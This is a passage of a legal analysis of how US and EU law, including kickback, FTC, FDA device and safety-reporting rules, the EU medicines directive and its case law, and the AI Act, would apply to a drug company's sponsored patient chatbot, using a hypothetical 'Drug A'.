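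The user's relationship with the chatbot may matter too. Hamilton distinguished advertising from payments to people who exploit their existing relationships with patients or doctors. Someone who has discussed her headaches with a chatbot every week for a year may trust it more than a clinician she has never met. The decisions Hamilton discusses involve influence by people, so it is unclear whether a court would treat influence through software the same way.

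It also matters who gets the money. If the drug company builds the chatbot itself, it pays no outsider for the referral, and only its payments to the telehealth firm are open to question. Hamilton remarked that if everyone in the braces case had worked for the same company, their conduct apparently wouldn't have been a federal crime. Payments to an outside developer could also be questioned, but Venable's *Defense-Friendly Anti-Kickback Statute and False Claims Act Marketing and Advertising Decisions* (2025) notes that a fee for booking appointments online is not automatically a violation, so a developer could perhaps charge one for each user who clicks through.

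Taking money to make the chatbot recommend Drug A would be riskier for the developer. The statute covers payments for referrals and for "recommending" a purchase, and Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks for software alerts. But those alerts were shown to doctors, and the Drug A chatbot addresses patients, as advertising does. If every paid recommendation were a crime, ordinary drug advertising would be one too, so a court would probably look for some further influence over the prescriber. The result may depend on which court hears the case. McDonald Hopkins' *Seventh Circuit clarifies Anti-Kickback Statute* describes a growing split among appeals courts over payments to advertisers.

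The kickback statute leaves at least one easy way to steer patients. The maker of Drug A could run its own chatbot, tell users to see their usual doctor, and pay nobody for the referral. The company would not break the kickback rules, however strongly the chatbot favoured Drug A.

### False claims of independence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Mondaq's *Pharmaceutical Direct To Consumer Programs* notes that Section 5 covers the marketing of prescription drugs. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

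Suppose the home page of the Drug A chatbot carries the promise "Our sponsor has no influence on the answers." If the system prompt makes the model list Drug A first, the promise is false. It is probably also material, because a user who knew the truth might look elsewhere or read the list more sceptically. The FTC could object even if every medical statement in the answers were accurate. This makes Section 5 useful against accurate lists ordered to suit the sponsor, the kind of steering that drug-promotion law handles worst.

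The case would be less clear if the developer had given the model no such instruction but had filled the chatbot with the sponsor's documents. The company could argue that nobody from sales had written or edited any of the answers. But a reasonable user would probably take "no influence" to mean that the sponsor's interests don't affect what she reads, in which case the promise would still be misleading.

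A company can protect itself by promising less. For example, it could truthfully tell a chatbot's users that "our sponsor does not review individual answers" even if the sponsor wrote the system prompt. The FTC might still call that statement a misleading half-truth, but it would need to show that users understood it as a broader promise. Pfizer's promise about Health Answers, which doesn't cover the links, raises a milder version of this issue, though nothing suggests that the promise is false.

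In 2023, the FTC required the online counselling company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had promised to keep people's health information private and then shared it with advertisers such as Facebook. A drug company would risk the same complaint if its migraine chatbot collected a health profile "only to improve your answers" and the company then used it to email people about Drug A.

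The gap is larger when the company names the sponsor plainly and never claims to be neutral. The FTC would then have to argue that users assume a health chatbot is impartial and that the company misled them by staying silent. It could make that argument with good evidence of what users believe, but the case would be harder to win than one about a false statement on a home page. A rival could also complain to the National Advertising Division, an industry forum that reviews advertising claims, but companies take part voluntarily.

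### State laws on chatbots

Some states have written rules specifically for chatbots. Utah's 2025 statute on mental-health chatbots, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), deals directly with sponsorship. A company that supplies such a chatbot has four main duties:

- If the chatbot advertises a product in a conversation, it must clearly label the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product.
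- The company may not use what a user types to decide whether to show her an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. The only exception lets it decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself.
- It may not sell or share her messages or identifiable health information, apart from a few exceptions such as sharing the health information needed to run the chatbot.
- The chatbot must tell her that it is AI before she first uses it, when she returns after more than a week, and whenever she asks.

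Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation, and a court can make it give up the money it earned.

The law doesn't cover the Drug A chatbot, because it applies only to generative chatbots that hold conversations like a therapist's and seem able to provide therapy or help with mental health conditions. But suppose the company also sold an antidepressant and ran a chatbot for people with depression. A user asks what she can take, and the chatbot recommends the company's drug. If that answer is an advertisement, labelling it wouldn't make it legal, because the chatbot used her question to decide what to advertise. Read literally, the law would prevent the company from promoting its drug in reply to any question.

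Because the chapter doesn't define "advertise", the company would no doubt argue that the answer was information rather than advertising. Utah would then face much the same difficulty as the FDA in deciding when an answer becomes promotion. The rule is clearer for messages sent later. The restriction on using what people type isn't limited to advertisements inside the conversation, so if a user told the chatbot she felt low, it would appear to bar the company from using that to email her about its antidepressant.

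The law leaves room for steering in three ways. It doesn't cover software that gives only scripted output, so a test like the one Lilly funded on WebMD would probably fall outside it. The advertising rules allow a chatbot to recommend a specific licensed professional, and don't exclude one the sponsor pays. The ban on sharing messages with third parties works best against an outside developer that wants to pass them to a drug company. If the drug company supplies the chatbot, it already has the messages, and its marketing staff may not count as a third party.

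Utah's broader disclosure rules also require people in regulated occupations to prominently disclose their use of generative AI in high-risk interactions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). A patient would learn from this disclosure that she was dealing with software, but not who had paid for it.

Rules against posing as a clinician have the same limit. California's Assembly Bill 489, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI systems and their advertising from using words that imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A company would risk breaking this law if it called its chatbot "Dr Migraine" and had it write "as your doctor, I'd suggest Drug A". But it could rename the chatbot "Migraine Helper", delete "as your doctor" and still have it suggest Drug A.

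### When a symptom checker is a medical device

Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for certain other purposes. A symptom checker that tells someone with pain behind one eye that she probably has migraine fits this definition, whether or not it names a medicine. The FDA could require the company to show that the software works safely before releasing it, something drug-promotion law doesn't require.

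Congress has excluded some medical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) lists four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. It must display or analyse medical information, make its recommendations to health professionals, and let them review the basis for those recommendations themselves.

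The Drug A chatbot fails because its users are patients. Treating patients differently from doctors is sensible. A doctor who sees "possible migraine" can check the chatbot's reasons, examine the patient's eye and reject the suggestion. The patient may not know that a red eye and blurred vision point to something more urgent, so showing her the chatbot's sources wouldn't protect her in the same way.

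Under a separate policy on device software, the FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules against software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. A careful reply to the user with eye pain, listing several causes and the warning signs, would be much like the output of such software, but a reply of "This is migraine, and you don't need to see anyone" would not. It is unclear whether a free-flowing conversation counts as a checklist.

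In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software. Previously, software for professionals could qualify for the exclusion only if it offered several options. The agency now says it generally won't enforce the device rules when the software gives a single recommendation, such as one FDA-approved drug, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Danzis and Dworkin point out that the FDA didn't explain how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate, and that it could reverse the policy.

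The change makes little difference to a chatbot for patients, but it matters if the maker of Drug A also builds a version for doctors. That version could now recommend Drug A alone and escape the device rules, provided Drug A were the only suitable choice. This would be hard to claim for most patients, because several generics do the same job, but the maker would still have an interest in deciding that its drug was the only suitable one.

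The FDA also revised its policy on general wellness products, which promote healthy living without claims about disease. The new version allows a wearable device to suggest that the user see a health professional when a reading is outside the range for wellness use, but the device may not name a disease or recommend a treatment. The Drug A chatbot discusses migraine, so it can't qualify. A sleep-and-stress tracker from the same company perhaps could, and its suggestion to see a professional might lead users to a clinic that the company pays. The kickback rules might apply to that payment even though the tracker named no disease or drug.

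Neither guidance deals with medical chatbots. Utah and California have written rules for them and the FDA hasn't, but the agency hasn't left chatbots entirely to the states. The federal definition of a device still applies, and the FDA could act against a dangerous chatbot without issuing new guidance. Danzis and Dworkin suggest that the FDA may still be working out its approach, keeping its options open, or preparing guidance specific to AI.

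Utah requires labels and protects users' messages, and California restricts the use of titles such as "doctor", but neither state does the FDA's job of checking whether a chatbot can tell migraine from glaucoma. If the FDA doesn't check this either, that is left to the company, or to the courts after someone has been hurt.

### Reporting side effects

The fourth user of the Drug A chatbot writes, "I have felt dizzy since I started Drug A." The maker of an approved drug must review information about possible side effects from any source, including messages to its own chatbot. It must report an event to the FDA within 15 days if the event is both serious (for example, it puts the patient in hospital) and unexpected (the approved label doesn't list it). Most other events go into periodic reports, which PolicyRisk says are due every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year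 after that. The company must keep its side-effect records for ten years.

A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable person reporting the event, a suspected drug and the event. The user's message contains the drug and the event, and she is presumably both the patient and the person reporting. But if she hasn't logged in, the company may know nothing else about her. Even an age or initials can help make a patient identifiable, so one follow-up question might make her message a valid report. Dizziness would usually go into a periodic report unless it was serious, for example if she had fainted and been taken to hospital.

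The company has to record what she wrote even if it hasn't established that Drug A made her dizzy, so it can't wait for the chatbot to assess the cause. This is sensible because one report rarely proves anything, but 200 similar ones may show the FDA a pattern.

A chatbot may miss side-effect reports that a trained member of staff would catch. Software can easily detect a message containing "dizzy" and "Drug A", but a user might instead write, "My head's been swimming since the new tablets." Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 users each mentioned a side effect and the software flagged 95% of their messages. The other 500 reports would never reach the safety staff. The company could lower the threshold for flagging a message, but its staff would then read more false alarms.

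In March 2026, the FDA published final guidance on these reports, *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data*. It replaces a 2003 version and clarifies how companies should use newer or increasingly common sources of safety information, including social media and patient-support programmes. The 2003 version already treated reports from support programmes as "solicited", like those from a study, because the company had organised the data collection. The company therefore had to assess whether the drug might have caused the event, whereas with a spontaneous report, companies assume that the person who made it suspects the drug.

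The distinction between spontaneous and solicited reports is hard to apply to chatbots. A stranger who types a complaint into the public Drug A chatbot appears to be making a spontaneous report. If the chatbot belonged to a support programme and asked every patient each Monday, "How have you felt since your last dose?", a patient's reply would look solicited. Many chatbots could receive both kinds of report in the same week, so the company would need to record who raised the subject.

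Reporting duties also give companies good reasons to have a supportive chatbot collect more personal information. A useful report on the dizzy user would include her age, her dose, when the dizziness began, her blood pressure and what else she takes. Safety staff would also want a way to contact her. Since 1 October 2026, companies have had to send individual reports in a new electronic format, according to FDA's *E2B(R3) Data Standards; Regional Data Elements and Implementation Schedule*. Having a chatbot ask for these details one at a time is an efficient way to fill in the fields.

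The same details would be valuable to the marketing department. Someone who reports dizziness may be about to stop taking Drug A, and the company could send her encouragement to continue. The safety rules give the company a reason to collect the information, but they don't require it to show the information to anyone in sales. The company could log side effects separately for safety staff, as Abedu and colleagues' Canadian bot does, and explain why it wants contact details before asking for them.

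The chatbot should first tell the patient that Drug A can raise blood pressure, that she should have hers checked, and that fainting or chest pain needs urgent care. It can then ask the company's questions, but she should be able to skip them.

If the maker of Drug A gives an independent chatbot developer an unrestricted grant and has no access to the conversations, it doesn't receive a patient's message that the drug makes her dizzy. The company may never learn about her dizziness, and it has nothing to report. General AI assistants have no duty to pass such messages to a drug's maker or the FDA, so a patient who tells one about her dizziness would have to report it herself.

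## The European ban on advertising prescription medicines to the public

In the United States, the maker of Drug A may promote it to patients if the company keeps to the approved use and gives a fair account of the risks. In the European Union, the company may not promote Drug A to patients, even in a balanced answer, because the drug is a prescription-only medicine. It can discuss the drug with the public only if it is informing people rather than advertising. The European Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, has drawn that distinction in cases about a journalist, a company website and two pharmacy businesses. It doesn't appear to have heard a case about software that writes its own answers.

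### What the directive counts as advertising

The ban comes from Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's general code on medicines for people. Member states must pass their own laws to carry out the directive, so a company accused of illegal advertising would usually face a case under national law in a national court. The EU's Court of Justice has held that member states may add conditions on advertising only where the directive allows it.

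The British government's legislation website reproduces the definition in *Article 86* (2020). Advertising is any form of door-to-door information, canvassing or inducement "designed to promote the prescription, supply, sale or consumption of medicinal products". "Door-to-door" is an odd description of a website, but the Court reads "any form" broadly and accepts that the definition can cover information on the internet. The article then excludes:

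- the labelling and the leaflet in the pack
- correspondence needed to answer a specific question about a particular medicine, with any non-promotional material sent along with it
- factual announcements and reference material, such as side-effect warnings and price lists, if they make no claims about the product
- information about health or diseases that contains no reference, "even indirect", to medicines.

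A message that fits none of these exclusions is advertising only if it is designed to promote a medicine. Most of the argument about chatbots concerns the phrase "designed to promote".

Article 88 requires member states to prohibit advertising prescription-only medicines to the general public. The main exception is for vaccination campaigns that national authorities have approved. Companies may advertise medicines that people can use without a doctor, although a country may ban this for those its health system can reimburse.

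Even where advertising is permitted, a chatbot could break the rules on its content. Under Article 90, an advertisement to the public may not suggest that seeing a doctor is unnecessary, in particular "by offering a diagnosis". If the maker of Drug A also sold a non-prescription painkiller, it could advertise the painkiller, but its chatbot would probably break this rule by telling someone, "You have a tension headache, so try our tablets."

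### Who can be an advertiser

Frede Damgaard, a Danish journalist who wrote about health foods, had prepared the information material for Hyben Total, a rosehip product sold for gout, gallstones and many other complaints. Sales stopped in 1999, when the product failed to get authorisation as a medicine. In 2003, he wrote on his website that the rosehip powder in Hyben Total was supposed to relieve the pain of gout and arthrosis, and that the product was on sale in Sweden and Norway. A court in Århus fined him for advertising a medicine that was illegal to sell in Denmark. He appealed, arguing that he didn't work for the maker, had no interest in its sales and had not been paid for what he wrote.

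In *Damgaard* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that a person can be advertising a medicine even if they are completely independent of its maker. The directive defines advertising by the purpose of the message, not by who publishes it, and a misleading claim can harm people whoever makes it. A national court must weigh the person's relationship with the maker together with the content of the message and the nature of the activity. The Court left the Danish judges to decide whether Damgaard's statements were designed to promote Hyben Total.

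Under the FDA's 2014 draft, a drug's maker that gives an independent developer an unrestricted grant isn't responsible for the developer's chatbot. In Europe, the grant wouldn't settle whether the chatbot's answers are advertising. A regulator could pursue the developer and treat the grant as one piece of evidence about the developer's purpose.

Applying *Damgaard* to a general AI assistant with no link to Drug A's maker seems a stretch, though a broad reading might allow it. Damgaard chose to write about one product, whereas an assistant that mentions Drug A because of its training data isn't promoting it on anyone's behalf or for any purpose of its own. The ban would be much easier to apply if the assistant's owner sold drug companies a place in its answers.

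Damgaard also invoked freedom of expression. The Court replied that if his statements were advertising, convicting him could be a reasonable and proportionate way to protect public health. A drug company would therefore be less likely to succeed with this argument in Europe than in the New York courts that decided *Caronia* and *Amarin*.

### Leaflets for people who look for them

In the most important case for chatbots, MSD Sharp & Dohme had put pages about three of its prescription medicines, Vioxx, Fosamax and Singulair, online without a password. The pages showed only the pack, what the medicine was for and the leaflet. Merckle, a competitor, sued in Germany and won in the first two courts. The second held that even factual information of this kind was advertising. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was unsure and referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

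In *MSD Sharp & Dohme GmbH contre Merckle GmbH* (2011), the European Court of Justice agreed that objective information can be advertising if its purpose is to promote a medicine. But it held that a maker's financial interest doesn't prove that purpose. The company might want to help patients who have lost the leaflet, or to show that it has nothing to hide.

The Court concluded that a company may put information about a prescription medicine on its website if only people who look for it will find it, and the information consists solely of a faithful copy of the pack and a complete, word-for-word copy of the leaflet or the summary of product characteristics (the official European description of a medicine, written for professionals). The company may not post information that it has selected or rewritten in a way that only an advertising purpose can explain.

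Most answers from a generative chatbot would fall in the wide range between a complete copy and a rewrite that only advertising can explain.

#### The argument that a chatbot informs

The Court distinguished "pull" services, where people go looking for information, from "push" services such as pop-up windows, which create a strong presumption of advertising. A chatbot looks like a pull service because it shows nothing about Drug A until somebody types a question, and nobody else sees the reply.

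The chatbot selects and rewords information, but usually for an innocent reason. A patient who wants to know whether to take a tablet with food would rather read one sentence than four pages. If that sentence is accurate, the chatbot may have left out the rest for reasons other than advertising. The judges also hoped that patients who could read reliable information before an appointment would have more productive conversations with their doctors. A clear answer might help with that more than a leaflet a patient can't follow.

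#### The argument that a chatbot advertises

Whether the chatbot is a pull service depends on what the user was looking for. The Court accepted MSD's website partly because people with no interest in a medicine wouldn't come across it by accident. A user who asks "What can I take?" wants pain relief and may never have heard of Drug A. Although she opened the chat, she didn't ask about Drug A, so the chatbot's mention of it is as unrequested as a pop-up.

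The Court also relied heavily on the fact that the medicines authorities had approved the leaflet, which by law can't contain anything promotional. No authority has approved the chatbot's sentence about Drug A. The company can point out that the sentence came from an approved document, but the same document can contain true sentences about both how well the drug works and blood pressure, and a person or the software has to choose which to show the patient.

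The Court referred to selection by the manufacturer, whereas here, strictly, the language model selects. That difference seems a weak defence for the maker of Drug A, because the company set up the model, directly or through its developer, knowing that it would select.

#### What would show the purpose

A national court has to look at all the circumstances, so the company's internal records would be important evidence. An instruction for the chatbot to open with Drug A would be very hard to explain except as advertising. Even without such an instruction, if a paired test showed that the sponsor's documents moved Drug A up the list, the company would need to give a reason other than promotion for choosing those documents.

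The safest design is a chatbot that finds the right leaflet and displays all of it, perhaps scrolled to the relevant paragraph. This does only a little more than a search box, so a company might reasonably doubt that it justifies paying for a language model.

Experimental evidence casts doubt on one step in the Court's reasoning in *MSD*. The judges recognised that a patient's request might lead a doctor to prescribe a medicine other than the one the doctor first preferred. They saw no particular danger in this if either medicine would be acceptable, because doctors have a professional duty not to prescribe unsuitable ones. But in the Kravitz trial, naming Paxil made doctors far more likely to prescribe an antidepressant, even to actors playing patients who probably didn't need one. The trial took place in the United States and its actors mentioned a television advertisement, so it doesn't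 show how a leaflet affects German patients. It does suggest that requiring a prescription protects people less than the judges assumed, which is a reason not to extend their ruling to a persuasive chatbot.

### Promotion that names no medicine

A court ruling on a discount offer in Latvia has made it much harder for a company to avoid the ban by having its chatbot talk about treatment without naming Drug A.

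In March 2016, the pharmacy company EUROAPTIEKA offered 15% off any medicine to customers who bought at least three products. The Latvian authorities stopped the promotion under a national decree. EUROAPTIEKA objected that the directive covers only advertising for specific medicines and that its offer had not mentioned any.

The European Court of Justice's *EUROAPTIEKA* (2022) rejects this argument. The definition refers to "medicinal products" in general, and a general promotion can lead people to take too many medicines as easily as a specific one can. The Court gave the example of advertising an entire class of medicines for the same disease. If the rules didn't cover such advertising, companies could largely escape the ban on advertising prescription medicines by leaving out the names.

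Suppose a migraine chatbot writes, "Modern prescription treatments can stop an attack. Ask your doctor about them." Under the usual American approach, this probably counts as disease awareness. In Europe, the exclusion for health information doesn't cover the message, because the message refers to medicines. It is illegal advertising if the sponsor's purpose is to increase prescriptions. The same reasoning applies to a rare-disease symptom checker that tells users "There is now a treatment for this", a case the FDA's documents don't settle.

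The Court repeated in its ruling that purely informative material stays outside the rules, so not every mention of treatment is advertising. A public hospital's chatbot could probably use the same two sentences about prescription treatments lawfully, even if they are illegal when a drug company uses them, because the test is based on purpose.

The Court limited the directive's scope in February 2025, in *Apothekerkammer Nordrhein v DocMorris NV* (2025). DocMorris, a Dutch mail-order pharmacy, had offered German customers money off unspecified prescription medicines, rewards of €2.50 to €20, and vouchers for later purchases. According to the European Court of Justice's press release, *Member States may authorise advertising measures* (2025), the price cuts and rewards fall outside the directive. A patient who already has a prescription has only the pharmacy left to choose, so these offers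 don't promote the consumption of prescription medicines. The directive does apply to the vouchers, because customers could spend them on non-prescription medicines.

A chatbot could therefore tell patients which pharmacy will fill their prescription most cheaply without necessarily advertising a medicine. The ruling is much less useful for defending a "Talk to a clinician" button, because nobody has chosen a medicine when the user clicks it. The Court also slightly oversimplifies the patient's position, since a person with a prescription can leave it unfilled or stop taking the medicine after a week. Drug companies run support programmes partly to prevent this.

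### The four users in Europe

The directive treats patients as part of the general public. People taking Drug A can't prescribe or supply it, so Article 88 bars the company from advertising it to them, even after a doctor has prescribed it. A message sent after the prescription probably has a different purpose, though, because the doctor has already chosen the medicine and the patient now needs to know how to use it.

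| Message to the Drug A chatbot | Reply that is probably information | Reply that is probably advertising |
|---|---|---|
| "I get pain behind one eye. What is it?" | Several possible causes and the signs that need urgent care | "This could be migraine, and new prescription medicines can help" |
| "What can I take?" | Advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist | A description of Drug A, even with its risks |
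| "Can I take Drug A daily to prevent attacks?" | A warning not to, the authorised use and the full leaflet | A summary of the one trial in which daily use worked |
| "I have felt dizzy since I started Drug A." | The leaflet's warning about blood pressure and advice on when to get help | Encouragement to keep taking it, with no warning |

The user with eye pain is the easiest to answer lawfully, because a careful reply needn't mention medicines. But advertising law doesn't cover whether the reply is medically sound. If the chatbot wrongly told her that she had migraine and mentioned no treatment, the error would be a matter for device law.

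The ban most disadvantages users who ask what to take. They haven't asked about a particular medicine, so the exclusion for correspondence doesn't apply. Even a reply that satisfied the FDA's fair-balance rule would probably be illegal advertising in the EU. An accurate list of four prescription medicines is also risky after *EUROAPTIEKA*. A sponsor could perhaps discuss rest, triggers and when to see a doctor, but users would have to get a comparison of medicines elsewhere.

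The question about daily use is different because it names Drug A. "Correspondence" suggests letters, but a private written reply to one person is similar enough that a court might well accept it. The word "needed" is more restrictive. If the chatbot answers the question and then adds a paragraph on how quickly Drug A relieves pain, that paragraph isn't needed. This exclusion resembles the American policy on unsolicited requests, but the directive sets no detailed conditions on who writes the answer or how the question arose. A button suggesting the question would still be good evidence that the company wanted to promote daily use.

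The dizzy user is the only one of the four who has clearly started the drug. Giving her the leaflet's safety information is easy to defend, and European safety rules, like the American ones, require the company to handle her message as a possible side-effect report. Encouraging her to stay on Drug A is harder to classify. The definition covers promoting "consumption", so this could be advertising even though it doesn't win a new customer. A reminder to take the next dose as prescribed also increases consumption, strictly speaking, but it only helps her follow a decision she and her doctor have made.

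A company can maintain this distinction more easily by running a separate chatbot for people already taking the drug and requiring a code from the pack or the clinic to open it. Ticking a box marked "I take Drug A" would be much weaker evidence that someone takes the drug. The distinction is harder to apply to a tool like VIK Sep, the Novartis-backed chatbot for people with multiple sclerosis, because its intended users include patients on any company's drug. A helpful answer about treatments might reach someone who is thinking of changing theirs.

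### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany's law on advertising medicines, the *Heilmittelwerbegesetz*, allows advertising for prescription medicines only to doctors, dentists, vets, pharmacists and others who may lawfully trade in them. It also allows advertising for remote diagnosis and treatment only where accepted medical standards don't require the patient to be seen in person. A migraine chatbot that advertised an online consultation would have to satisfy that rule too. Health apps that Germany's public insurers pay for may not contain any advertising.

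German companies can sue a competitor themselves without waiting for a regulator to act. Merckle took its competitor to court, and the pharmacists' association for North Rhine obtained injunctions against DocMorris. This makes Germany a plausible place for the first lawsuit over a sponsored chatbot. A rival maker of migraine drugs could ask the Drug A chatbot what to take, save a few hundred answers and show them to a judge. Suing would also carry a risk for the rival. After most of the injunctions had been overturned, DocMorris claimed about €18.5 million in damages from the association.

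The German industry also regulates itself through the FSA, a voluntary body whose codes cover its members' dealings with health professionals and patient organisations. Its rules on patient organisations would matter if the sponsor paid a migraine charity to offer the chatbot under the charity's name.

The United Kingdom kept the ban after leaving the EU. Taylor Wessing's *beginners guide to medicines advertising in europe* notes that companies can't advertise prescription-only products to the public in either place. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, enforces the law. The industry also has its own code, which the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) publishes and the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) applies when somebody complains.

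Several of the code's rules fit the Drug A chatbot well. Companies may give the public factual, balanced information about prescription medicines, but may not make statements meant to encourage people to ask for a particular one. They may run disease-awareness campaigns, but must take particular care when their own product is the only medicine for the condition. When a member of the public asks for advice on a personal medical matter, the company must decline and recommend a health professional. Applied literally, that last rule would stop the chatbot from discussing possible causes of this user's eye pain or advising the user on what to take.

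Companies have more freedom in patient-support programmes, where they can supply factual, non-promotional material to people who already have a prescription. But the code expects a qualified person at the company to certify material for patients in its final form before anyone uses it. A company can meet that requirement with a scripted bot, but a generative bot's answers have no final form to certify because it produces them during the conversation. It is unclear whether the PMCPA would let the company certify the bot's system prompt, documents and fixed warnings instead.

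The PMCPA doesn't appear to have published a ruling on a generative chatbot for patients, and no court in Germany or the United Kingdom, nor the European Court of Justice, appears to have ruled on a drug company's chatbot. The absence of cases doesn't show that companies are complying, because a complainant needs to have seen the chatbot's answer and usually only one person has.

### The new medicines directive

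The EU has just adopted a replacement for the 2001 directive. The Commission proposed it in April 2023, and the European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026 (Loyens & Loeff, *EU Pharma Package Approved*, 2026). Directive (EU) 2026/2649 appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026 and enters into force on 23 December, but most of its provisions apply only from December 2028 (EPTRI, *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted*, 2026). Until then, the 2001 rules continue to apply, and each country has to write the new ones into its own law.

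The advertising rules change less than the rest of the package. Crowell's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the compromise text, describes a refinement of the existing system. Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) reports that the final texts carry forward the framework the institutions had agreed. According to Crowell, the definition of advertising no longer mentions door-to-door information or canvassing, and now covers "any form of information, activity or inducement" designed to promote medicines. This removes the already weak argument that a chatbot falls outside the definition because it isn't door-to-door. The new definition keeps the words "designed to promote", so courts will still have to decide what the company was trying to do.

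The new definition also expressly covers advertising that doesn't refer to a specific medicine, which CMS's *EU pharma package* lists as Article 175(1)(h). This adds the main point of *EUROAPTIEKA* to the directive. Member states may go further and ban all advertising of unspecified medicines, apart from vaccination campaigns. In a country that did so, a chatbot could not promote even non-prescription painkillers as a group.

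Other changes matter more for what a company tells doctors, or tells the public about non-prescription medicines:

- Advertising may not denigrate another medicine.
- It may claim that one medicine is safer or more effective than another only if the official summaries of both products support the claim.
- Advertising to the public may not refer, even indirectly, to a recommendation by health professionals, or by people such as influencers whose fame or work could encourage consumption.

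The comparison rule could restrict a chatbot for doctors that retrieves new research. A company can now cite a sound trial comparing its drug with a rival's even if the official summaries don't mention the trial yet, as long as the results don't contradict the summaries. CMS expects that citing such a trial in advertising will become illegal, however good the trial is. A developer would then have to stop the chatbot from using some of the most relevant evidence it could find, at least in answers that promote the sponsor's drug. This would protect doctors from selective comparisons but also delay their access to useful findings.

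The reform apparently leaves the courts to draw the central distinction between information and advertising. The Commission once supported a separate part of the directive on what companies may tell the public about prescription medicines, but Parltrack, a database of EU legislation, records that proposal as lapsed or withdrawn. A list of what companies may say would have helped both the maker of Drug A and anyone trying to work out whether the company's chatbot was legal.

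### AI, device, data and consumer law

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Users of the Drug A chatbot would therefore know that no doctor is writing to them, but this rule doesn't require anyone to tell them that a drug company is paying.

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Listing Drug A first probably doesn't qualify, because paying more for the same relief isn't a significant harm. A hidden instruction to play down symptoms so that patients stay on the drug might qualify. The preamble to the Act states that ordinary advertising isn't manipulation in itself if it complies with the law, but a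 company promoting a prescription medicine to the public couldn't rely on that.

The Act's heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems, which will include many AI medical devices. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

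Device law applies to a chatbot sooner than advertising law does. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment before it goes on the market. A symptom checker that suggests migraine would usually need evidence that it works, which advertising law does not require. Whether the regulation applies depends on the software's intended purpose, so a sponsor may prefer to describe its chatbot as general education. That description would be hard to defend if the chatbot asked someone ten questions about their headaches and then named a likely cause.

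The General Data Protection Regulation gives health information special protection. If the user with eye pain entered her blood pressure and headache history, the company would normally need her explicit consent to use them for marketing, and she could withdraw it. But an email promoting Drug A would still break the advertising ban even if she had agreed to receive it. In the *Lindenapotheke* case of October 2024, also from Germany, the Court of Justice held that national law may let a company sue a competitor for breaching the regulation.

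The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers some steering that is hard to prove under medicines law. It prohibits traders from hiding the commercial purpose of what they publish, and from giving search results without disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. A consumer authority could argue that the rule on search results applies to a chatbot's list of treatments because a user who types "What can I take?" is searching, even though the list isn't quite a page of search results. This would be most useful for non-prescription painkillers, which the sponsor may advertise and which people buy without a doctor checking their choice.
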